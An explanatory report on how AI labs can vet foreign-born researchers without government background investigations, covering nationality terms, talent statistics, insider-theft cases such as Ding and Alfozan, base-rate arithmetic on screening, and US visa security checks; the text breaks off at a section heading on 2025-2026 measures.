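# Screening foreign-born AI researchers without government background investigations

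## AI labs' foreign-born staff and the checks labs cannot obtain

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, hire researchers worldwide. They can run pre-employment screening, in which an employer checks a candidate's identity, degrees, past jobs and criminal record itself or pays another company to do so. These checks work fairly well for someone who has always lived in the United States or Britain, because universities, courts and former employers there answer enquiries. They may turn up very little about someone who spent years in a country whose institutions do not answer, or whose answers an outsider cannot verify. Governments can screen their own cleared staff more thoroughly with background investigations, which use official records and interviews to examine a person's life, but private labs cannot order these.

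Suppose a researcher spent eight years studying at a Chinese university and then working at a Chinese technology company. Her papers are good, she interviews well, and she is applying to join the team that trains an American lab's largest model. The job would put her close to the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. The lab can read her papers and call her co-authors, but it cannot easily find out whether her old employer did military work, whether an official ever took an interest in her, or even whether the dates on her CV are right. The lab must decide whether to hire her even though those eight years are an unverifiable history, meaning it can obtain no independent record of them that it has reason to trust. This gap is not evidence of wrongdoing, since an honest applicant and a planted one would both have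 it.

### Foreign-born, foreign national, foreign person

Public debate about such hires confuses three terms that cover different people. *Foreign-born* people were born abroad, whatever their current citizenship. A *foreign national* is anyone who is not a citizen of the country where they work. *Foreign person*, a term from US export-control law, is the narrowest because it excludes citizens, permanent residents (green card holders), and protected persons such as refugees.

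Which of these terms apply to the candidate would depend on her immigration status. On an H-1B, the temporary US visa for skilled workers, she is foreign-born, a foreign national and a foreign person. With a green card, she is no longer a foreign person. Once she naturalises, she is only foreign-born. These changes would not make any more of the eight years verifiable. An American-born citizen who had spent the same years at the same university and company would have the same gap in his record, but no rule based on these terms would apply to him.

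Visa screening covers only people who need a visa, while clearance rules depend on citizenship, so a green card does not help. Export rules apply to foreign persons, a term that excludes lawful permanent residents, and their consequences can be abrupt. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to cut off its foreign-person employees from two of its models for about two weeks, according to Just Security's July 2026 article *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Mint's *AI national security threat* reported that the OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in a company conference room is a Saudi citizen and a lawful permanent resident. A rule about foreign persons would not have covered him, even though he is a foreign national.

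### How many researchers come from abroad

The labs do not publish the share of their staff who are foreign-born or foreign nationals. The available percentages all describe wider populations, and most count people by the country where they studied, not by birthplace or nationality.

*Voices of Innovation* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that at least 152 of 217 top US-based AI researchers, or 70 percent, were foreign-born or foreign-educated. This is the most often cited figure. CSET selected the 217 by combining three overlapping lists of US-based researchers, made up of the 100 with the most AI papers between 2010 and 2021, the 100 with the most citations, and the 100 with the highest h-index, a score that combines papers and citations. It then checked their backgrounds using CVs, LinkedIn profiles and biographies. The most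 common origin was China, with 50 researchers, followed by India with 14.

Just Security dates this figure to July 2023, but the career data stop at September 2022 and the papers at 2021. The category is also wide. Someone born in Ohio who took a master's degree in England counts. In the other direction, CSET left out anyone whose background it could not establish. About 74 percent of the group worked mainly at universities while publishing, which makes it an odd proxy for a lab. The most-cited list comes closer, since 61 of its 100 members worked in industry, and there the foreign-born or foreign-educated share was 69 percent, so the result does not seem to depend much on the university scientists. It remains a portrait of an older generation, mostly over 45. (The same number also appears in Lawfare for another group altogether: roughly 70 percent of college-educated tech workers in Silicon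 Valley were born outside the United States.)

The other standard source is *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) from MacroPolo, a Paulson Institute think tank that has since closed. It covers researchers with papers at the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* reports a random sample of 186 papers, with 867 authors, and a margin of error of 7 percent. "Origin" in this study means the country of a person's undergraduate degree. The candidate would always count as Chinese, and a student who left Shanghai at eighteen for college in Boston would count as American.

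Worldwide, 47 percent of the sampled authors were of Chinese origin in this sense, up from 29 percent in 2019. Among those working at US institutions, 38 percent were of Chinese origin and 37 percent of American origin, according to *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?* (2025), by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. These shares agree with MacroPolo's own text, which gives 75 percent for the two groups together. The one-point difference is too small to be meaningful given the margin of error.

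A second 38 percent figure is doubtful. Just Security attributes to MacroPolo the finding that 38 percent of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences earned their first degrees in China, regardless of where they work now. The number matches a page headed "Version 3.0" of *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, on an archive site under MacroPolo's name. But MacroPolo announced when it closed that it would publish no new work there, and the page's figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier data. The page presents 38 percent as a rise from 29 percent and omits the 47 percent that MacroPolo found in between. It also puts the share of China-educated researchers working in China in 2019 at 16 percent, while *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang 2025) gives 37 percent, based on the original 2019 dataset, which Sheehan helped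 build. Until someone accounts for the page, the 38 percent to use is the 2022 figure for authors at US institutions.

Counts from 2025 and 2026 are more recent but much less complete. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reported that all 11 researchers Meta named for its new Superintelligence Lab were immigrants, seven of them born in China. These were star hires, so they don't represent lab staff in general. *Immigrant founders are making the United States the global leader in AI* (IFP, 2025) found that 25 of 42 leading US AI companies had an immigrant founder as of April 2025, but this is little evidence about their staff.

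Visa data are the closest available substitute for a company's count of foreign-born staff. Metz and Tan report that Meta received about 6,300 H-1B approvals in 2025. Rahman (2026) found in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* that Anthropic had 219 people approved across fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* pointed out that approvals over several years are not a current headcount. They also leave out staff with other visas or green cards and naturalised citizens.

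Most senior AI researchers in the United States were probably born or educated abroad, and more than a third of the conference authors working there in 2022 had first studied in China. Outsiders can only guess how closely the labs resemble this wider field.

### What a government can find out

In the United States, a background investigation begins with a long questionnaire about where the applicant has lived, studied, worked and travelled, whom she knows abroad, what she owes and whether she has been in trouble with the law. Investigators check her answers by searching police, court and credit records, querying other agencies' files, and talking to former supervisors, neighbours and often the applicant herself. Officials weigh the results against published guidelines, whose factors include foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. The investigation is more thorough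 for posts in which a person could do more damage. A commercial screening firm can buy some of the same court and credit records, but it has no access to intelligence files.

The government investigates a company's employees to decide whether to grant them security clearances, which allow access to classified information. A lab's weights are very valuable, but they are commercial property and ordinarily not classified, so working on them is not grounds for a clearance. Under the federal industrial-security rule, 32 CFR Part 117, the government must also clear the firm itself before the firm or its employees can have access to classified information. A firm cannot apply for this clearance on its own; a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it for work that requires classified access. A lab with a classified contract can therefore get the staff on that contract cleared,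 but it cannot use the contract to obtain investigations of the team training its next commercial model.

Non-citizens also do not qualify for a clearance, according to *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs most US background investigations. Under section 117.10(k) of the same rule, a non-citizen who requires access to classified information may instead be granted a Limited Access Authorization. It goes no higher than Secret, covers one specific programme or project, and ends when that work ends. DCSA says explicitly that the authorization does not amount to eligibility for a clearance. If the candidate naturalised and had a sponsor, she could seek a clearance, but American investigators still could not make inquiries in person in Beijing.

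The government may yet help labs vet their staff. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, of June 2026, directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and it lists help with personnel vetting as one possible form. Just Security suggests that agencies could keep the sensitive information to themselves and send the lab only a recommendation about access. The terms of any such help are still open.

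### What there is to steal, and who might steal it

Model weights are the obvious target. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training a new model by more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft of weights and other intellectual property, according to its stock-market filing, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Training methods are harder to guard because some are short enough for a researcher to memorise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that some secrets worth $100 million are a few lines of code, as reported in TechRider's *CEO-ul Anthropic susține că spioni din China încearcă să fure „secrete algoritmice”*. Labs also hold unreleased models, which an employee may be able to use or misuse without copying anything, and plans for what to build next and with whom.

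An insider is someone with authorized access who steals, leaks or sabotages. A planted insider takes the job in order to do so. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Anthropic said in a filing that people seeking employment under false identities have targeted the company and that it expects more of them. Someone who applies under a false identity is not necessarily a spy, since some impostors want only the salary.

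Other insiders were honest when they joined. An outsider may recruit an employee later, with money, friendship or sex. OpenAI's security training includes a scenario in which a stranger with a child approaches a parent at a playground and asks about work, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Mint carried in October 2026. A government may instead coerce an employee, for example by threatening relatives who still live within its reach. Some insiders act on their own, out of greed, grievance or conviction, or to take files to their next employer, and they need no foreign connection to do so.

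Screening at hiring is mainly useful for detecting planted insiders. It may also reveal that a candidate has family whom a government could threaten, though this is not evidence that she is dishonest. It can hardly detect that someone will be recruited later. Aviv Nahum, whose company sells software for detecting insider risk and so has an interest in the point, told the Journal that checking identity once and trusting the person afterwards misses threats that develop over time.

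Nobody has published a credible count of spies at the labs. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies were already inside the two companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. NDTV's account offers no evidence for this opinion. His complaint that the labs do little vetting deserves somewhat more weight, because both companies hired him. Anthropic told the Financial Times that its personnel vetting is strict, Constantin reports. Both statements could be true if Coxon is comparing the labs with the defence industry and Anthropic is comparing itself with ordinary technology companies.

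### The checks a lab can use instead

Labs must rely on a series of partial checks. If a candidate needs a visa, government officers screen her first, for their own purposes. The lab then verifies her identity, degrees and jobs as far as the institutions will confirm them. In Britain, it can follow the method of the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, the government's minimum pre-employment check, which is not a clearance. The lab can also ask about substantive contacts, meaning continuing travel, business, financial or official ties to a country of concern, and judge them person by person. Employment and privacy law limits what it may ask and how it may use the answers. Export rules may require a licence before she sees certain technology.

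The last measure is to limit the candidate's access after she joins and to monitor the most sensitive systems. Just Security proposes matching the depth of vetting to the level of access. Most foreign-person staff would only have their immigration status checked and their names screened against government restriction lists. People who query unreleased models, or who test models for dangerous weapons or hacking knowledge, would also have their substantive contacts reviewed. The few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face a detailed questionnaire and continuing checks. Under this scheme, the lab could hire the candidate now, start her on work that doesn't involve the weights, and postpone the harder decision about giving her access to them until a job required it.

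## What past insider cases show about screening at hiring

Pre-employment screening can only find what already exists on the day of the check. In the four insider cases below where the dates of hiring and of the first act that prosecutors describe are both public, the employee had held the job for at least a year before that act. These cases can't show how often labs hire planted insiders, because a well-prepared plant may go unnoticed. They do suggest that an employer could usually have found very little in advance.

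Juries convicted two of the people below, Linwei Ding and Ahmad Abouammo. The others face charges that no court has tested.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding is a Chinese national who moved to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree. He worked for several Silicon Valley companies, joined Google in 2019 and became a lawful permanent resident in 2021, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. He developed software for the data centres where Google trains large AI models, so he had legitimate access to confidential designs for its chips and systems.

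The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* summarises the 2024 indictment and dates the first upload to May 21, 2022, three years after Google hired Ding. He allegedly copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those to a personal account, which evaded Google's leak-detection software. About three weeks after the first upload, a young Chinese company offered him the post of chief technology officer. He then spent five months in China, where he took part in fundraising meetings for that company, and by the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan.

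According to the indictment, Google staff noticed another upload in December 2023, and Ding told an investigator that he had only wanted a record of his own work. Google did not search his older network activity until the end of that month, after learning that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Another employee had allegedly been scanning Ding's badge at a Google building while he was away to make him appear present.

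In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charge requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August for lack of that proof but let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He sentenced Ding on September 1 to 12 months minus one day, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and Ding is appealing.

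The dispute over motive bears directly on screening. After the verdict, the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* said the evidence showed Ding meant to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government. It also cited his application to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, a scheme to attract skilled people to China. But he applied in late 2023, after the thefts, which ran from May 2022 to April 2023. Chhabria found no indication at trial that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). In an earlier order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), he had described "overwhelming evidence" that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan. On the court's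 findings so far, Ding stole from his employer to start a competitor. News reports published after the acquittal, including one in The Indian Express, still describe him as convicted of stealing on behalf of China.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

OpenAI hired Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, as an engineer in July 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found an audio recorder on about September 30, 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Alfozan had no authority to attend meetings there, but security cameras had filmed him near the room on several dates. Staff found the device during a routine check, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian account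 of Financial Times reporting.

Prosecutors say his laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings, including dozens of meetings over three weeks in September. OpenAI believes someone installed the device around September 28, so the alleged recording must have begun before then. The first alleged act therefore came about 14 months after he joined.

The FBI arrested him on October 9. He has pleaded not guilty to one federal charge of intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with spying or stealing trade secrets, but their account of what he was doing has changed several times. In October they wrote that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both (The Straits Times, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*). In November they told the court that they knew of no evidence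 that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government (Hindustan Times, *‘No spy story’*). Days later they said that many of the recordings involved possible trade secrets and that he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government (The Straits Times, *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*). Judge Alex Tse released him on a $1 million bond on November 24, remarking that there was "no spy story" in the case at that point. The trial is set for January 20, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

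Alfozan's lawyers deny that he has any special or covert ties to the Saudi government. Antena 3 reports that they describe him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. OpenAI said it had no indication of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*.

Some of Alfozan's Saudi contacts were public. Antena 3 reports that he hosted a roundtable in San Francisco that the Saudi communications minister attended. Throughout 2025 and 2026 he exchanged messages with a member of the royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia, according to the court filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal*. He answered that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. Job offers from home are not unusual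 for engineers at leading labs. The more worrying allegation is that he used an internal tool to look up OpenAI's meetings with Saudi officials and with Humain, the kingdom's state-backed AI company.

### Twitter employees and the chip engineers

The best-known conviction of a technology worker for serving a foreign government is that of Abouammo, a former Twitter employee found guilty in 2022 of spying for Saudi Arabia. Mint reports that he sold private information about users linked to critics of the kingdom for hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. He was an American citizen. According to the 2019 criminal complaint, he joined Twitter in November 2013 and began looking up users' data in December 2014, soon after a Saudi official gave him a luxury watch.

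The same complaint alleges that a second employee, Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen who joined Twitter in August 2013, began searching accounts in May 2015. The company confronted him that December. He left the country before prosecutors charged him and has never stood trial.

The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* describes a case with a link to Iran, brought in February 2026. The defendants are two sisters, Samaneh and Soroor Ghandali, who worked at Google and then at another company, and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, who worked at a third. The three allegedly shared files on processor security and cryptography across their employers' devices. Google's monitoring systems detected Samaneh Ghandali's activity in August 2023, and the company cut off her access. Prosecutors say she then signed an affidavit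 denying that she had shared anything, while she and her husband continued to photograph confidential documents on computer screens. The night before the couple flew to Iran that December, she allegedly took about 24 photographs of his work screen, which were later opened in Iran on one of her devices. The release does not allege that the Iranian government requested or received the material.

Two other recent chip cases are about exports, so they are weak evidence about who steals from an employer. Taiwanese prosecutors detained an Nvidia employee in a smuggling investigation, and American prosecutors charged Super Micro's co-founder over server shipments to China, as noted in The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Disputes between American companies are more relevant. xAI has sued an engineer who went to OpenAI, claiming that he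 took confidential files with him, and Apple and OpenAI are in litigation over similar claims. The conduct alleged in these disputes doesn't require the involvement of a foreign government or a foreign employee.

| Person and employer | Legal position | Immigration status | Hiring to first act | Motive | How it came to light | Possible sign at hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Convicted of theft; espionage counts overturned; appealing | Chinese national; permanent resident from 2021 | 3 years | His own company, according to the judge | Google noticed an upload, then learned of his company | None known |
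| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Charged; pleaded not guilty | Saudi citizen; permanent resident from 2020 | About 14 months (alleged) | Disputed | Staff found the recorder | Public post at a Riyadh investment firm; perhaps the royal contact |
| Ahmad Abouammo, Twitter | Convicted in 2022 | US citizen | 13 months | Money | FBI investigation, after he had left | None known |
| Ali Alzabarah, Twitter | Charged; never tried | Saudi citizen | About 21 months (alleged) | Alleged recruitment by Saudi officials | Twitter confronted him over his account searches | None known beyond nationality |
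| Ghandali sisters and Khosravi, Google and others | Charged | Not in the Justice Department's release | Hiring dates not in the release | Not in the release | Google's monitoring | Family ties between staff of rival firms |

### What a hiring check would have shown

The two AI company cases are evidence against the view that unverifiable history is the main danger. When Google hired Ding in 2019, he had lived in the United States for nine years, earned an American degree and worked for several American employers. Google could have confirmed nearly all of his recent history by telephone. The Chinese business ties that prosecutors describe began in 2022, so no questionnaire in 2019 could have found them.

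Alfozan's career would have been even easier to verify. His LinkedIn profile lists a first degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a master's from Berkeley and five years at Meta, according to Hindustan Times' *Who is Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI employee caught planting a recording device*. His lawyers say he had lived in the United States for 15 years. He was about to be interviewed for citizenship when the FBI arrested him.

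Asking him about substantive contacts would have turned up something relevant. In 2023 he became a venture partner at Raed Ventures, an investment firm in Riyadh that listed him on its website. His messages with the royal may have begun before OpenAI hired him, since prosecutors date them only to "throughout 2025 and 2026". But many honest engineers advise investors in the country where they grew up. A sensible lab that knew all this might well have hired him anyway and kept him away from its dealings with Saudi Arabia.

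Asking again after hiring would have had a better chance of working than screening at hiring. Ding spent five months in China while employed at Google, and regular questions about outside work would at least have forced him to lie about it. But four or five cases are a small and odd sample, limited to people whom employers caught or noticed. Researchers have counted prosecutions over much longer periods to learn who usually spies.

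### Who spies, in the long-run data

The largest count is Alex Nowrasteh's *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. It identifies 1,485 spies in the United States from 1990 to 2019, of whom 890 were foreign-born, 583 were born in the United States, and 12 had unknown origins. About 60 percent of the spies were foreign-born, compared with 8 to 14 percent of the population over that period. Firms were the victims in only about 16 percent of cases, and most of the rest involved the government.

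Nowrasteh's figures are real evidence that identified spies are disproportionately foreign-born, but they also show that such spies are rare. The 890 foreign-born spies come to about 30 a year, in a foreign-born population that grew from roughly 20 million to 45 million. The rate at AI labs is presumably higher, because they are far more attractive targets than the average workplace, but these figures don't show how much higher.

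The Defense Department's Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) has studied a different population, Americans involved in espionage. Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017) examined 209 of them, covering 1947 to 2015. Her earlier *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), which covered 173 people, found that offenders since 1990 were more likely than their predecessors to be naturalised citizens and to have foreign ties. Two-thirds of these later offenders had volunteered to spy, and 80 percent received no payment.

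Most of the people in the PERSEREC data had held security clearances, so they had already passed the kind of government investigation that labs cannot order. Passing one therefore does not guarantee later loyalty. The data cannot show how well investigations work overall, because they leave out people whom investigations kept out or deterred from applying. The studies also cover only Americans, so they cannot be used to compare citizens with foreign nationals.

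*Prosecuting Chinese 'Spies'* (2018), by the law professor Andrew Chongseh Kim, covers theft from companies. Kim examined 136 cases from 1997 to 2015, with 187 defendants, under the Economic Espionage Act, the law that prosecutors later used against Ding. He inferred ethnicity from names and found that the share of Chinese defendants rose from 17 percent before 2009 to 52 percent afterwards. Names don't show birthplace or citizenship, so the defendants he counted as Chinese could include people whose families have been American for generations.

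The rise could mean that more people of Chinese heritage stole secrets, or that investigators began to look harder at them. Probably both happened, and prosecution counts cannot show how much each contributed. Suppose insiders who steal secrets are equally common in two groups of the same size, but the FBI catches half of those in the first and a tenth of those in the second. Court records would show five times as many offenders in the first group. If companies and investigators use those records to decide whom to watch, they will keep catching more offenders in the first group. Prosecution counts also include innocent people, such as those wrongly prosecuted under the China Initiative, the Justice Department's programme against Chinese economic espionage.

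The record is also biased because it includes only detected cases, and the people involved may be clumsier than the rest. Ding used a personal account with his own employer, and whoever bugged OpenAI's conference room hid the device in toilet paper. A trained intelligence officer might not leave such evidence. Companies may also prefer to dismiss a suspect quietly. The true number of insiders is therefore higher than the number of convictions, but nobody knows by how much, or whether the missing cases have the same mix of nationalities.

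### Screening for a rare trait

Even a good check performs badly when almost nobody has the trait it looks for. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate, the share of a group who are insiders. The likelihood ratio is the chance that the check flags an insider divided by the chance that it flags an innocent person. The posterior odds are the odds that a flagged person is an insider.

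Suppose, with all figures assumed, that a lab has 2,000 staff, four of whom are insiders. The prior odds that a given employee is an insider are 4 to 1,996, or 1 to 499. Suppose also that the lab has a check that flags 80 percent of insiders and 5 percent of everyone else, which would be remarkably good for a test of loyalty. Its likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 5, or 16. The posterior odds that a flagged employee is an insider are then 16 to 499, or about 1 to 31.

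On average, the check flags 3.2 of the four insiders and 99.8 of the 1,996 innocent staff. Only about 3 percent of these 103 flagged people are insiders, so a manager who treated a flag as proof would almost always be wrong. A flag is still informative, because a flagged person is about 15 times as likely to be an insider as a randomly chosen colleague.

The cases above suggest that an 80 percent detection rate is much too high for a check at hiring. Suppose that only one of the four insiders was planted and the other three turned later. Those three were honest when they applied, so the check would flag them no more often than other honest applicants. It would catch an average of 0.95 insiders out of the four, and fewer than 1 percent of the people it flagged would ever become insiders.

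Nationality is a much weaker signal than the assumed check. Suppose that 600 of the 2,000 staff hold one nationality and that three of the four insiders are among them. Members of that group are then seven times as likely to be insiders as other staff, but only 0.5 percent of them are insiders. Flagging the whole group would miss the fourth insider and put 597 innocent people under suspicion, about six times as many as the check would.

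If the lab applied the check only to the group, it would flag about 32 people, of whom about 7 percent would be insiders. Each flag would be more likely to be correct than if the lab checked everyone, but the lab would catch an average of only 2.4 of the four insiders instead of 3.2. Nationality has some predictive value in this example because the example assumes it does. Whether an employer may lawfully use it is a separate question.

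The same formula applies to an unverifiable history. If honest and planted applicants from a country are equally likely to have a gap in their records, the likelihood ratio for them is 1, and a gap doesn't change the odds that an applicant is a plant. A gap counts against a candidate only if plants have such gaps more often than honest people with a similar past. A capable intelligence service might well give its plant a tidier record than most honest applicants have.

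A second check helps only if it draws on different information. If the lab gave the 103 flagged people another test of the same quality, and the two tests' errors were independent, about 7.5 would fail both, and a third of those would be insiders. Two questionnaires about foreign relatives would not have independent errors, because an innocent person with a large family in Shanghai would fail both for the same reason.

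### How many insiders to assume

The figure of four insiders is an assumption, and some people with inside experience think there is good reason to worry about the number. Jacob Coxon said he was "90% sure" after a podcast host pressed him for a figure, according to NDTV. His answer is an opinion and cannot be used as a base rate.

Coxon's claim that a lab of 2,000 people has a 90 percent chance of containing at least one spy is consistent with about 99.9 percent of the staff being innocent. If each employee has the same, independent chance of being a spy, the claim implies a chance of roughly 1 in 870 per person, or an average of 2.3 spies in the lab.

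Randy Watt told the Wall Street Journal, Mint's source, that catching one person means "half a dozen" more are out there. This too is opinion, and Watt has a commercial interest because his firm sells security assessments. If there were seven insiders among the 2,000, the share of flagged staff who are insiders would rise from 3 percent to 5 percent. With twenty, five times as many as the example assumes, it would rise to 14 percent, and most of the people the lab flagged would still be innocent.

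### One theft against many false alarms

A security officer could fairly reply that many false alarms are acceptable, because stolen weights cannot be recalled and a single theft might do more harm than a great many unnecessary interviews. Hospitals similarly follow up worrying scans knowing that most will turn out to be harmless.

The arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose a theft would cause a loss of $100 million, the value Dario Amodei put on some training secrets, and acting on a flag would prevent it. If a flag is right once for every 31 mistakes, acting on it is worthwhile when each mistake costs less than about $3.2 million. For the nationality flag, which is right once for every 199 mistakes, the limit is about $500,000. An extra interview costs far less than either amount. Refusing to hire a good researcher might cost more than $500,000, since OpenAI paid Alfozan a base salary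 of $385,000 plus equity and presumably expected to get more than that back. If stolen weights were worth far more than $100 million, as they could be, the same calculation would support even harsh measures.

But the calculation overstates the case for using the flag. Other defences would stop some insiders even without screening, and some insiders would steal things of little value. A wrongful refusal also harms the applicant, which a company will leave out if it counts only its own losses. The reply is therefore a good argument for asking more questions of people who will handle the weights, but a much weaker one for turning them away.

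The bigger difficulty is that an intelligence service that learns which nationality a lab distrusts can recruit people of other nationalities. If that left only one of the four insiders in the flagged group of 600, the flag would catch one, fewer than the 1.2 that picking 600 employees at random would catch on average. The lab would still believe itself protected, and it might relax its checks on the people the service was now approaching.

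Foreign governments can recruit people who are not their own nationals. Saudi Arabia paid Abouammo, an American citizen who worked at Twitter, and the PERSEREC studies describe many Americans who spied for foreign powers, most of them volunteers. But a government may find it easier to approach people who share its language, and easier still to threaten those whose relatives live under its control, so it would probably have to spend more time and money if it lost that route. How much more is unknown and would vary by country. Beijing, for example, has leverage over some families that it could not easily replace with money. A lab that wants to make recruitment harder in this way would do better to ask each candidate about such pressure than to infer it from a passport, since two people with the same passport may have relatives in very different situations.

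## Security screening at the visa stage

Before a researcher from abroad starts work at a lab, a government has usually checked her at least once, with access to its own intelligence files. The lab learns almost nothing about what the officials looked at or found. It can infer from her visa only that they did not see sufficient reason to refuse her when they issued it.

That date may be long ago. Many researchers first come to the United States as students, and a student who takes a lab job can move to an H-1B without leaving the country. The immigration service runs its own checks when it approves the change, but the student does not have to see a consular officer again until she travels abroad and needs a new visa.

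### How the American check works

An applicant abroad first fills out an online form about her identity, travel, education and work. If she is coming on an H-1B, the lab hiring her has already filed a petition for her. Consular staff take her fingerprints and search government databases for earlier visa refusals, criminal records and watchlist entries. An officer then usually interviews her.

The officer also has to consider whether the applicant might carry sensitive technology out of the country. The main aid for this is the Technology Alert List, which names sensitive fields. The U.S. Department of State's *9 FAM 40.31 Exhibit I*, a page of the visa manual archived in 2012, gives the list's aims: to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction and missiles, to restrain military build-ups in certain regions, to keep arms and sensitive goods from terrorists and the states that sponsor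 them, and to preserve American advantages in militarily critical technologies. The last aim is broad enough to include AI. But the list is not public, according to *VISAS MANTIS and Implications for Trump's “Extreme Vetting”*, an article by the law firm Visaserve, so a lab cannot check whether it includes a candidate's speciality. The manual also described the list as not exhaustive, so officers could act on a field it left out.

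If the officer thinks the technology law may apply, the next step is to ask Washington for a security advisory opinion. Requests about technology transfer go under the code name Visas Mantis, a programme that dates from 1998. According to the U.S. Department of State's *9 FAM 40.31 Notes* (2012), these opinions are meant to keep officers' interpretation of the law consistent and to let other interested agencies contribute. An intelligence agency might recognise the candidate's old employer at this stage.

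To refuse her on this ground, the officer has to apply section 212(a)(3)(A) of the Immigration and Nationality Act. Under that section, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *9 FAM 40.31 Security and Related Grounds* (2009), the officer must know or have reasonable ground to believe that she is coming to do something the section forbids, such as evading the laws against exporting technology or sensitive information. Reasonable ground to believe requires far less evidence than a criminal conviction, but eight years that nobody can verify still do not show what she intends to do.

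While the agencies review the case, the officer normally refuses the application under section 221(g), but can reverse the refusal later. The applicant hears only that the case is in "administrative processing". Officers also use section 221(g) when a document is missing, so a lab should not treat such a refusal as a finding against its candidate.

The best-known audits of these waits are two decades old. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, sampled Mantis cases for science students and scholars from the spring of 2003 and found an average wait of 67 days. In *Border Security* (2005), it reported that the average had fallen to about 15 days by November 2004. These figures are too old for a lab to use in planning a 2026 start date, and they don't measure whether the checks caught anyone. General visa refusal rates don't measure this either, because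 officers refuse far more people for failing to show that they will go home than for reasons related to technology.

### Proclamation 10043

In May 2020, President Trump added a rule that suspends the entry of certain Chinese nationals who want to study or do research on an F visa, for students, or a J visa, for exchange visitors such as visiting scholars. The rule depends on where a person has studied or worked, regardless of what they intend to do. Undergraduates are exempt.

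Under the official text, govinfo's *Proclamation 10043* (2020), the suspension applies to people who now work, study or do research at, or on behalf of, a Chinese entity that "implements or supports" the country's "military-civil fusion strategy", and to people who did so in the past. It also applies to anyone who receives funding from such an entity. (The summary by the University of Massachusetts (2020) adds people who received funding in the past, which the official wording does not.)

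The proclamation, as reproduced in the speech archive American Rhetoric, defines the strategy as actions by the Chinese state, or at its behest, to acquire and divert foreign technologies and use them to advance its military capabilities. An officer still has to decide which universities and companies support that strategy. The government has not published its list of them, so labs and applicants cannot be sure in advance which ones count.

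If the government counts the candidate's old university among these entities, an officer would normally have to refuse her a visa for a doctorate in California, even if she had chosen the university at eighteen because it was close to home. If an American lab sponsored her for an H-1B instead, the proclamation would not apply, since it covers only F and J visas. Yet she would probably be working much closer to the weights of a leading model than any doctoral student. An officer could still request a Mantis opinion on her, but would then need some reason to believe she meant to break the law.

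The proclamation remains in effect until a president ends it. The University of Massachusetts was still advising applicants about it in August 2024.

### The measures of 2025 and 2026

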